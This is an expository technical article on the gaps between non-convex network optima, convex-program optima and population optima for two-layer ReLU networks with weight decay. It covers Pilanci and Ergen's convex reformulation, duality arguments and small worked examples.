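# Gaps between non-convex and convex optima, and between empirical and population optima, in neural network training

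## The training problem and the optimal values being compared

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means searching for weights that make some objective small, typically the error on a finite set of examples plus a penalty on large weights. This objective is a non-convex function of the weights, so it can have valleys of different depths, and a method that only moves downhill may settle in a shallow one. The examples are only a sample, so the lowest value on them generally differs from the lowest value that unlimited data would allow. Non-convexity and sampling each create a gap between two values. Researchers have bounded or measured these gaps, in some cases exactly, though nearly all the exact results concern networks with a single hidden layer.

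### Network, loss and penalty

The basic unit is a neuron, which takes an input vector $x$, forms a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $(t)_+=\max\{t,0\}$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. A two-layer ReLU network with $m$ hidden neurons computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,(w_j\cdot x)_+ .$$

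The vectors $w_j$ are the inner weights, the numbers $a_j$ are the outer weights, and $m$ is the width. Zeger and Pilanci, in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, call such a network shallow and any network with more layers deep. Many networks also have biases, constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum. Appending a 1 to every input has the same effect, so biases need no separate notation.

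Take $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the label that the network should output at $x_i$. The squared loss on one example is $\tfrac12(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, with a constant $\beta>0$ that sets its strength. Together they form the training objective that Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, study:

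$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\|w_j\|^2+a_j^2\bigr).$$

Zeger and Pilanci multiply the squared weights by $\beta$, while Pilanci and Ergen multiply them by $\beta/2$, so the same $\beta$ gives twice the penalty in Zeger and Pilanci.

The empirical risk is the average loss on the $n$ training examples. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that produced them. Suppose we predict the toss $y$ of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, by a constant $c$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(c-y)^2$, and the training tosses are heads, heads, tails. The empirical risk is lowest at $c=2/3$, where it is $1/9$. The population risk of that constant is $5/36$. The lowest population risk is $1/8$, at $c=1/2$.

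A sum of losses grows with the number of examples, so comparing it with the population loss requires the average loss. Dividing the training objective by $n$ replaces $\beta$ with $\beta/n$ and does not change the minimising weights.

### Two points on a line

A very small data set makes most of the quantities computable by hand. The inputs are the numbers $x=1$ and $x=-1$, both labels are 1, the network has no bias, and $0<\beta<1$. The objective is

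$$\frac12\bigl(f(1)-1\bigr)^2+\frac12\bigl(f(-1)-1\bigr)^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(w_j^2+a_j^2\bigr),\qquad f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j(w_jx)_+ .$$

A neuron with $w_j>0$ contributes only at $x=1$, and a neuron with $w_j<0$ only at $x=-1$. Setting every weight to zero gives an objective of 1, all from error. Two neurons with $(w,a)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ give $f(x)=|x|$, which matches both labels exactly, so the objective is $2\beta$, all from the penalty. The best weights balance error against penalty, and that balance depends on the width. For $\beta\ge1$, the penalty makes zero weights optimal at every width, so the example keeps $\beta$ below 1.

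The two points can also form a population. If a distribution gives each point probability one half, its population risk plus a penalty with constant $\beta/2$ equals half the expression above.

### Convexity, and where training can stop

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex and a ring is not. A function $g$ is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points, as with $t^2$. In symbols,

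$$g(su+(1-s)v)\le s\,g(u)+(1-s)\,g(v)\qquad\text{for all } u,v \text{ and } 0\le s\le1.$$

The squared loss is convex in the network's output but not in the weights, which Zeger and Pilanci trace to the product of inner and outer weights. In the two-point example with $m=2$, the neurons $(w,a)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ give an objective of $2\beta$ in either order. Halfway between the two orderings, each neuron has $w=0$ and $a=1$, the network outputs zero everywhere, and the objective is $1+\beta$. This is more than $2\beta$ whenever $\beta<1$, so the objective is not convex in the weights for those values of $\beta$.

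The set of functions that a network of fixed size can produce is also non-convex. One neuron can produce $(x)_+$ or $(-x)_+$, but not their average, $|x|/2$, which is non-zero on both sides of the origin. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that the set is non-convex for every activation function in common use.

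A global minimum is a point where a function takes its lowest value. A local minimum is a point where the function's value is no higher than at nearby points. For a differentiable function, both are stationary points, where the gradient is zero. The polynomial $g(t)=3t^4-4t^3-12t^2$ has stationary points at $t=-1$, $0$ and $2$, with values $-5$, $0$ and $-32$. The global minimum is at $t=2$. The point $t=-1$ is a spurious local minimum, meaning a local minimum whose value is higher than the global minimum's, and $t=0$ is a local maximum.

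In two or more dimensions, a stationary point can also be a saddle point, which is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. For example, the origin is a saddle point of $u^2-v^2$, which rises along $u$ and falls along $v$. Saddle points can be hard to recognise. Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, gives the example $x_1^2+x_2^3$. At the origin its gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature, but the function decreases as $x_2$ goes below zero.

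For ReLU networks, the gradient does not exist everywhere because the ReLU has a kink at zero. The usual substitute is the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all weighted averages of the limits of nearby gradients. A point is stationary if this set contains zero. For example, $t=0$ is a stationary point of $|t|$ because the nearby slopes are $-1$ and $1$, and zero is a weighted average of them.

Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, so a method that halts where the gradient vanishes has found the lowest value. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, describe convexity as a major guide in choosing loss functions for this reason, and note that without it gradient descent can stay at stationary points that are not global minima. Ma notes that minimising even a degree-four polynomial is NP-hard, which means no known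 algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Guarantees for networks therefore have to rely on the specific structure of their objectives.

### Four values and the gaps between them

Write $F_n(\theta)$ for the training objective at weights $\theta$, on the average scale, and $F(\theta)$ for the population risk plus the same penalty. Four numbers are then comparable:

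- the convex optimum $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$, which is the optimal value of a convex problem posed on the same training data;
- the network optimum $P_m$, the lowest value of $F_n$ over all networks of width $m$;
- the reached value $F_n(\hat\theta)$, where $\hat\theta$ are the weights at which training stopped;
- the population optimum $P_m^{\mathrm{pop}}$, the lowest value of $F$ over networks of the same width.

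The convex problem is a relaxation if its optimal value never exceeds $P_m$. For sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, Pilanci and Ergen constructed a convex program whose optimal value equals $P_m$.

The distance from the reached value to the population optimum splits as follows:

$$F_n(\hat\theta)-P_m^{\mathrm{pop}}=\underbrace{F_n(\hat\theta)-P_m}_{\text{optimisation gap}}+\underbrace{P_m-P_{\mathrm{cvx}}}_{\text{relaxation gap}}+\underbrace{P_{\mathrm{cvx}}-P_m^{\mathrm{pop}}}_{\text{sampling term}}.$$

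The optimisation gap is never negative, because $P_m$ is a minimum. The relaxation gap is never negative if the convex problem is a true relaxation. The sampling term can have either sign. It equals the sampling gap, $P_m-P_m^{\mathrm{pop}}$, minus the relaxation gap, so the sampling term and the sampling gap are equal when the relaxation gap is zero.

$P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ cancels out of this sum, but it is useful because $P_m$ is usually unknown. A solver can certify the optimum of a convex problem, whereas the lowest point of a non-convex objective is hard to verify even after it has been found. The difference $F_n(\hat\theta)-P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ can be computed, and it equals the optimisation gap plus the relaxation gap, so it is an upper bound on each of them. Pilanci and Ergen point out that their convex program gives such a bound for any weights, including those found by ordinary training.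 They also observed a positive optimisation gap when they fitted five points on a line with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. With 8 neurons, runs ended in local minima above the optimum, and more runs reached the optimum as they widened the network to 15 and then 50 neurons.

The sampling gap can be positive or negative, as the coin example shows. If a fair coin lands heads in two of three tosses, the empirical optimum is $1/9$ and the population optimum is $1/8$, so the gap is $-1/72$. If the coin's probability of heads is instead $0.1$, the population optimum is $0.045$ and the same three tosses give a gap of about $+0.066$. The gap averaged over samples is never positive, a downward bias that *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) describes as well known.

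Bottou and Bousquet's older decomposition, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, looks similar but measures different quantities. It splits the excess error of a trained model into an approximation error (the difference between the best function in the class and the best function of any kind), an estimation error (due to minimising on a sample) and an optimisation error (due to minimising inexactly). All three are differences in population risk, so the optimisation error can be negative, since weights that don't reach the empirical minimum sometimes predict new data better. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, measure optimisation error on the empirical risk instead. When the training objective has no penalty, their definition is the same as the optimisation gap above.

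### Close values, distant weights

If a convex function $g$ has its minimum at $u^*$ and curves upward in every direction at a rate of at least $\mu>0$, then $g(u)-g(u^*)\ge\frac{\mu}{2}\|u-u^*\|^2$, so a point with nearly the lowest value must lie near $u^*$.

Network objectives lack this property. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) describes two ways to change the weights of a ReLU network without changing its function: reordering the hidden neurons, and multiplying a neuron's inner weights by a positive constant while dividing its outer weight by the same constant. Rescaling generally changes the weight-decay penalty, which is smallest at one scale for each neuron. Reordering does not change the penalty. In the two-point example, swapping the neurons $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ moves the weights a distance of $2\sqrt2$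 without changing the objective. A network with $m$ distinct neurons has $m!$ orderings.

Exact symmetries are not the only cause. Petersen and colleagues construct a sequence of network functions that shrinks uniformly towards zero, although any weights that produce these functions must grow without bound. They conclude that gradient descent can reach a very small loss while its weights are still far from the optimal ones. Weight decay rules out such sequences because the penalty would grow with the weights.

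### Low training objective, high population risk

The sum of gaps starts from $F_n(\hat\theta)$, the objective on the training data. What a user of the network cares about is performance on new data, and there the relevant quantity is the excess population risk:

$$F(\hat\theta)-P_m^{\mathrm{pop}}=\bigl[F(\hat\theta)-F_n(\hat\theta)\bigr]+\bigl[F_n(\hat\theta)-P_m^{\mathrm{pop}}\bigr].$$

The second bracket is the sum of gaps, and none of the three gaps controls the first bracket. For the fair coin and $c=2/3$, the first bracket is $5/36-1/9=1/36$ and the second is $-1/72$, so the fitted constant is worse than the best one by $1/72$ even though its training value is lower. An inequality that Jiao and colleagues use implies that the excess is at most the optimisation gap plus twice the largest difference between empirical and population risk anywhere in the class. For a class that can fit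 almost anything, that difference may be too large for the bound to be useful.

Networks used in practice do belong to such classes. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units reached 99.34% accuracy on the training images and 10.61% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same architecture reached 100% on the training images and 50.51% on the test images. The two training accuracies are almost the same, so we cannot tell from them which network has learned something about photographs.

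In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) repeated the random-label test with 20 convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The networks therefore reached nearly equal training values with different functions as well as different weights.

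Language models can also memorise random data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models trained on uniformly random sequences of symbols have a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, and reports that every model with enough capacity memorised the small data sets completely. Such a model's loss on its training sequences can approach zero, but no model can do better on average than uniform guessing on a fresh random sequence.

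## A convex program with the same optimum as a two-layer ReLU network

The convex program that matches the network optimum $P_m$ for wide two-layer ReLU networks builds on the earlier idea that training becomes convex when the network can have infinitely many neurons.

Let $P_m$ and $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ stand for optimal values with the loss summed over the examples, which multiplies both by $n$.

### Networks as measures over neurons

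In *Convex Neural Networks*, Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues imagined a network that contains every possible hidden neuron. Training only has to choose the outer weights, since every choice of inner weights is already present. The output is linear in the outer weights, so a convex loss plus a convex penalty on them gives a convex objective. Their penalty was the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, which tends to make most weights exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero outer weights then form an ordinary finite network. For the hinge loss, a common loss for classification, they proved that $n+1$ neurons are enough.

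With a continuum of neurons, a measure has to replace the list of outer weights. Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007), in *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces*, extended the $\ell_1$ penalty to measures and proved that it still favours solutions with few non-zero terms. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, applied the same construction to ReLU networks. A signed measure $\mu$ assigns a positive or negative amount to each set of inner weight vectors $u$ with $\|u\|\le1$, and the network is

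$$f(x)=\int (u\cdot x)_+\,d\mu(u).$$

The total variation $\|\mu\|_{TV}$ is the total amount that $\mu$ assigns when signs are ignored. Formally, it is the largest value of $\int q\,d\mu$ over continuous functions $q$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. A finite network with outer weights $c_j$ on neurons $u_j$ corresponds to a measure made of $m$ point masses. As *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2020) notes, its total variation is just $\sum_j|c_j|$. The training problem becomes

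$$\min_{\mu}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl(\int (u\cdot x_i)_+\,d\mu(u)-y_i\Bigr)^2+\beta\,\|\mu\|_{TV}.$$

This is convex in $\mu$, because averaging two measures averages the outputs of their networks. At a fixed width, the average of two networks may not fit in that width. For example, the average of the one-neuron networks $(x)_+$ and $(-x)_+$ needs two neurons. All three functions are represented by admissible measures, each with total variation 1.

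The problem is still hard, since it has infinitely many unknowns. Bengio and colleagues and Bach both build the solution by adding one neuron at a time. Let $v_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ be the residuals of the current network. The most useful neuron to add is the one whose outputs correlate most strongly with them, which means solving

$$\max_{\|u\|\le1}\ \Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,(u\cdot x_i)_+\Bigr|.$$

Suppose the outer weights of the current neurons are optimal. If the maximum is at most $\beta$, no further neuron can lower the objective and the network is globally optimal. Otherwise, the method adds the new neuron and re-optimises the outer weights, which is a small convex problem. For a version that caps the total variation instead of penalising it, Bach shows that the error after $t$ additions shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, as long as every search finds the best neuron.

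The difficulty now lies in that search. The sum contains a convex function of $u$ for every positive residual and a concave one for every negative residual, so it can have many local maxima. Bach shows that for ReLU neurons, finding the maximum is NP-hard, even to within a constant factor.

Bengio and colleagues met the same obstacle with threshold and tanh neurons. With threshold neurons, the search means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error, which takes on the order of $n^3$ steps for inputs in the plane and is NP-hard as the dimension grows. They tried an easier convex search instead, but it did not reliably come near the exact solution on a small artificial data set. Adjusting the inner weights by gradient descent after adding each neuron brought the network close to the global optimum, though they could check this only on two-dimensional data.

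### Rescaling and the first dual

Pilanci and Ergen avoided the infinite problem by deriving a convex program with finitely many variables. They started from the ordinary training objective with $m$ neurons and weight decay.

The derivation begins by finding the scale at which each neuron's penalty is smallest. Rescaling $(w,a)$ to $(\gamma w,a/\gamma)$ with $\gamma>0$, which leaves the function unchanged, gives the penalty

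$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Bigl(\gamma^2\|w\|^2+\frac{a^2}{\gamma^2}\Bigr)\ \ge\ \beta\,\|w\|\,|a|,$$

with equality when $\gamma^2=|a|/\|w\|$. At that scale the inner and outer weights have the same size, so every optimal network has $\|w_j\|=|a_j|$. Weight decay therefore costs $\beta\|w_j\||a_j|$ per neuron at the optimum. Write $u_j$ for the direction of $w_j$ and $c_j=\|w_j\|a_j$ for the rescaled outer weight. Let $X$ be the matrix with the inputs as rows and $y$ the vector of labels, and apply the ReLU to each entry of a vector. Then

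$$P_m=\min_{\|u_j\|\le1,\;c_j}\ \frac12\Bigl\|\sum_{j=1}^m c_j(Xu_j)_+-y\Bigr\|^2+\beta\sum_{j=1}^m|c_j|.$$

Allowing $\|u_j\|<1$ does not change the optimal value, because a shorter $u_j$ needs a larger $c_j$ to give the same output. The resulting problem is the measure problem limited to $m$ point masses. Weight decay, a smooth penalty on all the weights, therefore acts as an $\ell_1$ penalty on the neurons.

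The next step uses Lagrangian duality, which pairs a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem whose value is never higher. Introduce the vector of outputs $z$ as a separate variable, with the constraint $z=\sum_j c_j(Xu_j)_+$, and attach a multiplier $v_i$ to its $i$-th entry. The Lagrangian is

$$\frac12\|z-y\|^2+v\cdot z+\sum_{j=1}^m\Bigl(\beta|c_j|-c_j\,v\cdot(Xu_j)_+\Bigr).$$

For fixed $v$, the best outputs are $z=y-v$, and the terms in $z$ come to $v\cdot y-\frac12\|v\|^2$. Each term in the sum has minimum zero if $|v\cdot(Xu_j)_+|\le\beta$, and no lower bound otherwise. The $u_j$ can be any vectors in the unit ball, so the dual problem is

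$$\max_{v}\ v\cdot y-\frac12\|v\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |v\cdot(Xu)_+|\le\beta\ \text{ for all }\|u\|\le1.$$

At an optimum with equal primal and dual values, the multipliers $v$ equal the residuals $y-z$, and the constraint is the stopping test for adding neurons. Any $v$ that satisfies this constraint gives a lower bound on $P_m$ for every width $m$. The dual is convex and has only $n$ unknowns, but it has infinitely many constraints, and checking them for a single $v$ requires the hard search over neurons.

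Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, state that a straightforward dual of the original weight-decay objective is not tight, and that the $\ell_1$ form is therefore essential. This seems too strong. If the multipliers attach to the outputs, as they do above, the unscaled neuron contributes $\frac{\beta}{2}(\|w\|^2+a^2)-a\,v\cdot(Xw)_+$. This is bounded below for exactly the same $v$, so the dual is the same. The rescaling is still useful because it reveals the $\ell_1$ penalty.

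### Activation patterns

The constraint covers infinitely many vectors $u$, but they fall into finitely many groups. The activation pattern of a neuron is the list of training inputs on which it is active. Record it as a diagonal matrix $D$ with a 1 in position $i$ if $x_i\cdot u\ge0$ and a 0 otherwise. Let $D_1,\dots,D_G$ be all the patterns that some $u$ produces. The weight vectors compatible with pattern $g$ form a convex cone,

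$$K_g=\{u:(2D_g-I)Xu\ge0\},$$

where the inequality holds entry by entry. It requires $x_i\cdot u\ge0$ on the active inputs and $x_i\cdot u\le0$ on the others. Within the cone the ReLU is linear, since $(Xu)_+=D_gXu$.

Ergen and Pilanci illustrate this with the inputs $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$ and no bias. Three inputs allow $2^3=8$ lists of zeros and ones, but only four of them occur:

| Active inputs | Condition on $w=(w_1,w_2)$ | Example | Diagonal of $D$ |
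|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $w_1\ge0$, $w_1+w_2\ge0$ | $(1,0)$ | $1,1,1$ |
| $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ | $w_1<0$, $w_1+w_2\ge0$ | $(-1,2)$ | $1,1,0$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $w_1\ge0$, $w_1+w_2<0$ | $(1,-2)$ | $0,0,1$ |
| None | $w_1<0$, $w_1+w_2<0$ | $(-1,0)$ | $0,0,0$ |

The first two inputs point in the same direction, so no neuron without a bias can separate them. A neuron with $w=(1,1)$ and bias $-5$ can, because its weighted sums, including the bias, are $-1$ at $(2,2)$ and $1$ at $(3,3)$. Biases therefore allow more patterns. A neuron that is inactive on every input contributes nothing to the outputs, so Zeger and Pilanci leave out that pattern and count three for the same inputs.

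The dual constraint now splits into one condition for each pattern and each sign of $v$. For pattern $g$ and the positive sign, the condition is that $v\cdot D_gXu\le\beta$ for every $u$ in $K_g$ with $\|u\|\le1$. The left side is linear in $u$, and the allowed set is convex, so this small maximisation has a tight dual of its own. Without the cone, its maximum would be the length of the vector $X^{\top}D_gv$. The cone can only lower that maximum, and a vector of multipliers $\alpha_g\ge0$ accounts for the reduction. The condition holds exactly when some $\alpha_g\ge0$ satisfies

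$$\bigl\|X^{\top}D_gv+X^{\top}(2D_g-I)\alpha_g\bigr\|\le\beta.$$

The same condition with $-v$ and another vector $\alpha'_g\ge0$ handles the negative sign. Together, these conditions replace the search over neurons with $2G$ convex constraints on finitely many variables, though $G$ can be very large when the inputs have many dimensions.

### The second dual and the group Lasso

Taking the dual again gives a minimisation problem. Each constraint has the form $\|h\|\le\beta$, where $h$ is linear in the unknowns. Its multiplier is a vector $p_g$, which adds $\beta\|p_g\|-p_g\cdot h$ to the Lagrangian. Let $q_g$ be the corresponding vector for the constraint with $-v$.

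Maximising over $\alpha_g\ge0$ gives a finite value only if $(2D_g-I)Xp_g\ge0$, which is the requirement that $p_g$ lie in the cone $K_g$. The same holds for $q_g$. The terms in $v$ that remain are

$$v\cdot\Bigl(y-\sum_{g=1}^G D_gX(p_g-q_g)\Bigr)-\frac12\|v\|^2,$$

and their maximum is half the squared length of the vector in brackets. The result is Pilanci and Ergen's convex program:

$$P_{\mathrm{cvx}}=\min_{p_g,\,q_g\in K_g}\ \frac12\Bigl\|\sum_{g=1}^G D_gX(p_g-q_g)-y\Bigr\|^2+\beta\sum_{g=1}^G\bigl(\|p_g\|+\|q_g\|\bigr).$$

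When $\beta>0$, setting $v$ and all the multipliers $\alpha_g$ and $\alpha'_g$ to zero satisfies every norm constraint strictly. Since the problem is convex, Slater's condition then implies that the first and second duals have the same value. So $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ equals the value of the first dual, which gives $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}\le P_m$.

Apart from the cone constraints, this is a group Lasso. The ordinary Lasso is linear regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the coefficients, and it sets many of them to zero. The group Lasso penalises the length of each block of coefficients, so it sets entire blocks to zero. Here each block belongs to one activation pattern and one sign, and it stays at zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the loss at a rate of more than $\beta$ per unit of length. The three inputs in the table give six blocks, leaving out the pattern with no active inputs.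 The vector $p_g-q_g$ for the pattern $\{(2,2),(3,3)\}$ is a linear model that affects predictions only on those two inputs.

### Rebuilding the network

A solution of the convex program converts directly into network weights. Each non-zero $p_g$ becomes a neuron with a positive outer weight, and each non-zero $q_g$ becomes one with a negative outer weight:

$$(w,a)=\Bigl(\frac{p_g}{\sqrt{\|p_g\|}},\ \sqrt{\|p_g\|}\Bigr),\qquad (w,a)=\Bigl(\frac{q_g}{\sqrt{\|q_g\|}},\ -\sqrt{\|q_g\|}\Bigr).$$

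Since $p_g$ lies in $K_g$, the first neuron's contribution to the outputs is $a(Xw)_+=D_gXp_g$, as in the convex program. Its weight decay is $\frac{\beta}{2}(\|p_g\|+\|p_g\|)=\beta\|p_g\|$, which also matches. The cone constraint is essential because, for a vector outside $K_g$, the linear model $D_gXp_g$ would not be the output of a ReLU neuron.

The rebuilt network has the objective value $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$. If the width $m$ is at least the number of neurons in this network, then $P_m\le P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$. Duality gives the reverse inequality, so $P_m=P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$. The critical width $m^*$ is the smallest number of non-zero vectors $p_g$ and $q_g$ that an optimal solution of the convex program can have.

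Pilanci and Ergen also prove the result for losses other than the squared loss. In full, the theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network with scalar output, a loss $\ell(z)$ that is convex in the vector of outputs $z$, and weight decay $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j(\|w_j\|^2+a_j^2)$ with $\beta>0$. If $D_1,\dots,D_G$ are all the activation patterns of the training inputs and $m\ge m^*$, then

$$P_m=\min_{p_g,\,q_g\in K_g}\ \ell\Bigl(\sum_{g=1}^G D_gX(p_g-q_g)\Bigr)+\beta\sum_{g=1}^G\bigl(\|p_g\|+\|q_g\|\bigr),$$

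and the formulas above turn an optimal solution with $m^*$ non-zero vectors into an optimal network. Any spare neurons get zero weights.

The theorem holds for any inputs and labels, but it requires at least $m^*$ neurons because a narrower network may be unable to reach the convex optimum. This form of the convex program also requires a scalar output. With several outputs, each neuron has a vector of outer weights, so neurons can no longer be sorted by the sign of a single weight, and Ergen and Pilanci derive a different convex program for that case. They also extend the scalar result to biases and to other piecewise linear activations, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

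Zeger and Pilanci use the same $\beta$ in the training problem and the convex program, but their weight decay lacks the factor $\frac12$, so the matching convex penalty has the constant $2\beta$.

### Why $n+1$ neurons are enough

The bound on $m^*$ comes from Carathéodory's theorem. The convex hull of a set is the set of all weighted averages of its points. By the theorem, every point in the convex hull of a set in $n$-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most $n+1$ of the set's points. In a plane, for example, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners.

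Take an optimal network of any width, with outputs $z$ on the training inputs and total outer weight $T=\sum_j|c_j|>0$. Then

$$\frac{z}{T}=\sum_j\frac{|c_j|}{T}\,\bigl(\pm(Xu_j)_+\bigr),$$

where the sign is that of $c_j$. The coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, so $z/T$ is a weighted average of vectors in $n$-dimensional space. At most $n+1$ of these vectors suffice to produce the same point. Multiplying by $T$ gives a network with at most $n+1$ neurons, the same outputs on the training data and the same penalty. It is therefore also optimal. The number of weights per neuron plays no role in this argument, which depends only on the number of outputs to match.

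Bach uses a version of Carathéodory's theorem for cones and gets $n$ neurons instead of $n+1$. One way to see this is that $z/T$ must lie on the boundary of the hull, since otherwise a smaller $T$ would produce the same outputs. A boundary point lies in a face of dimension at most $n-1$, where $n$ points suffice.

If some network fits the labels exactly, then as the penalty strength $\beta$ tends to zero, $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}/\beta$ tends to the smallest $T$ for which $y$ lies in $T$ times the same hull. This $T$, which Pilanci and Ergen call the neural gauge, is the least total weight with which a network can fit the labels exactly.

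In an approach that Zeger and Pilanci review, Haeffele and Vidal treat the outputs $z$ as the unknowns and penalise them by the smallest weight penalty of any network that produces them. This makes the problem convex, but for general networks the penalty has no explicit formula. For two-layer ReLU networks, the group Lasso gives it as the minimum of $\beta\sum_g(\|p_g\|+\|q_g\|)$ over vectors $p_g$ and $q_g$ that lie in the cones and produce $z$.

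### A proof without duality

Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved the equality by translating networks into points of the convex program and back. In outline, take all the neurons of a network that share pattern $g$ and have positive outer weights, and add them up as $p_g=\sum_j a_jw_j$. The cone $K_g$ contains all such sums. Because the ReLU is linear on the cone, $D_gXp_g$ equals the combined output of these neurons. The penalty does not rise, since

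$$\beta\|p_g\|\ \le\ \beta\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\bigl(a_j^2+\|w_j\|^2\bigr).$$

Neurons with negative outer weights combine into $q_g$ in the same way. Every network of any width therefore corresponds to a point of the convex program whose objective value is no higher than the network's, which proves $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}\le P_m$ for all $m$. The rebuilding formulas give the reverse inequality once $m\ge m^*$. This argument is shorter than the duality argument, but it requires knowing the convex program in advance, whereas the duality argument derives it.

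The translation also gives all the optimal networks, whereas Pilanci and Ergen's theorem constructs only one. Wang and colleagues prove that, for $m\ge m^*$, every optimal network can be obtained by rebuilding a network from an optimal solution of the convex program, then reordering and splitting its neurons. Splitting a neuron $(w,a)$ replaces it with scaled copies $(\sqrt{\gamma_j}\,w,\sqrt{\gamma_j}\,a)$, where the $\gamma_j$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The copies have the same total output and penalty as the original.

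Their example has inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, labels $1$, $0$ and $0$, and $\beta=0.1$. There are six activation patterns, but the optimal solution has a single non-zero vector, approximately $(0.86,-0.79)$, which is active on the first and third inputs. The critical width is therefore 1, below the bound $n+1=4$. Wang and colleagues then trained a five-neuron network by gradient descent in two trials. The vectors $a_jw_j$ all fell on the segment between zero and $(0.86,-0.79)$, up to numerical error, so the trained neurons were split copies of the one optimal neuron.

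### The two-point example solved

The convex program gives the optimum for the example with inputs $1$ and $-1$, both labels equal to 1, and $0<\beta<1$. Positive and negative inner weights give one activation pattern each. The zero weight formally gives a third pattern, with both inputs active, but that pattern's cone contains only zero.

The program therefore has four variables, with $p_1,q_1\ge0$ for the first pattern and $p_2,q_2\le0$ for the second. The outputs are $f(1)=p_1-q_1$ and $f(-1)=|p_2|-|q_2|$. Both labels are positive, so negative contributions would only add error and penalty, and $q_1=q_2=0$ at the optimum. What remains is

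$$\min_{p_1\ge0,\;p_2\le0}\ \frac12(p_1-1)^2+\beta p_1+\frac12(|p_2|-1)^2+\beta|p_2|.$$

The two inputs no longer interact. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_1$ to zero gives $p_1=1-\beta$, and by symmetry $|p_2|=1-\beta$. Each output falls short of its label by $\beta$, so the errors add up to $\beta^2$ and the penalty is $2\beta(1-\beta)$. The optimal value is

$$P_{\mathrm{cvx}}=\beta^2+2\beta(1-\beta)=2\beta-\beta^2.$$

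The rebuilding formulas give two neurons, $(w,a)=(\sqrt{1-\beta},\sqrt{1-\beta})$ and $(-\sqrt{1-\beta},\sqrt{1-\beta})$. The network computes $f(x)=(1-\beta)|x|$, and its objective value is $2\beta-\beta^2$. At $\beta=0.5$ this is $0.75$, compared with 1 for both the exact fit and zero weights.

The first dual shows that no network of any width has a lower objective than the two-neuron network, whose residuals are $v=(\beta,\beta)$. Any neuron with $|u|\le1$ is active at no more than one of the inputs, and its output there is at most 1, so its correlation with the residuals is at most $\beta$. Therefore $v$ satisfies the dual constraint, and the dual value is $v\cdot y-\frac12\|v\|^2=2\beta-\beta^2$, which equals the network's objective.

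The convex program has a unique solution with two non-zero vectors, so the critical width is $m^*=2$, which equals Bach's bound of $n$. A single neuron can respond to only one of the two inputs, so its best objective value is higher.

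## When the convex optimum lies below the network optimum

A two-layer ReLU network with fewer than $m^*$ neurons has a positive relaxation gap. If it reached $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$, merging its neurons pattern by pattern would give an optimal solution of the convex program with fewer than $m^*$ non-zero vectors, which contradicts the definition of $m^*$. In the two-point example, $m^*=2$, so the gap is positive at width one.

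### One neuron for two points

Losses are again sums over the examples. A neuron with $w>0$ outputs $c=aw$ at $x=1$ and zero at $x=-1$, and its penalty is at least $\beta|c|$. The best such neuron therefore solves

$$\min_c\ \frac12(c-1)^2+\frac12+\beta|c| .$$

The minimum is at $c=1-\beta$, and a neuron with $w<0$ does equally well on the other side. Hence

$$P_1=\frac12+\beta-\frac{\beta^2}{2},\qquad P_1-P_{\mathrm{cvx}}=\Bigl(\frac12+\beta-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\Bigr)-\bigl(2\beta-\beta^2\bigr)=\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{2}.$$

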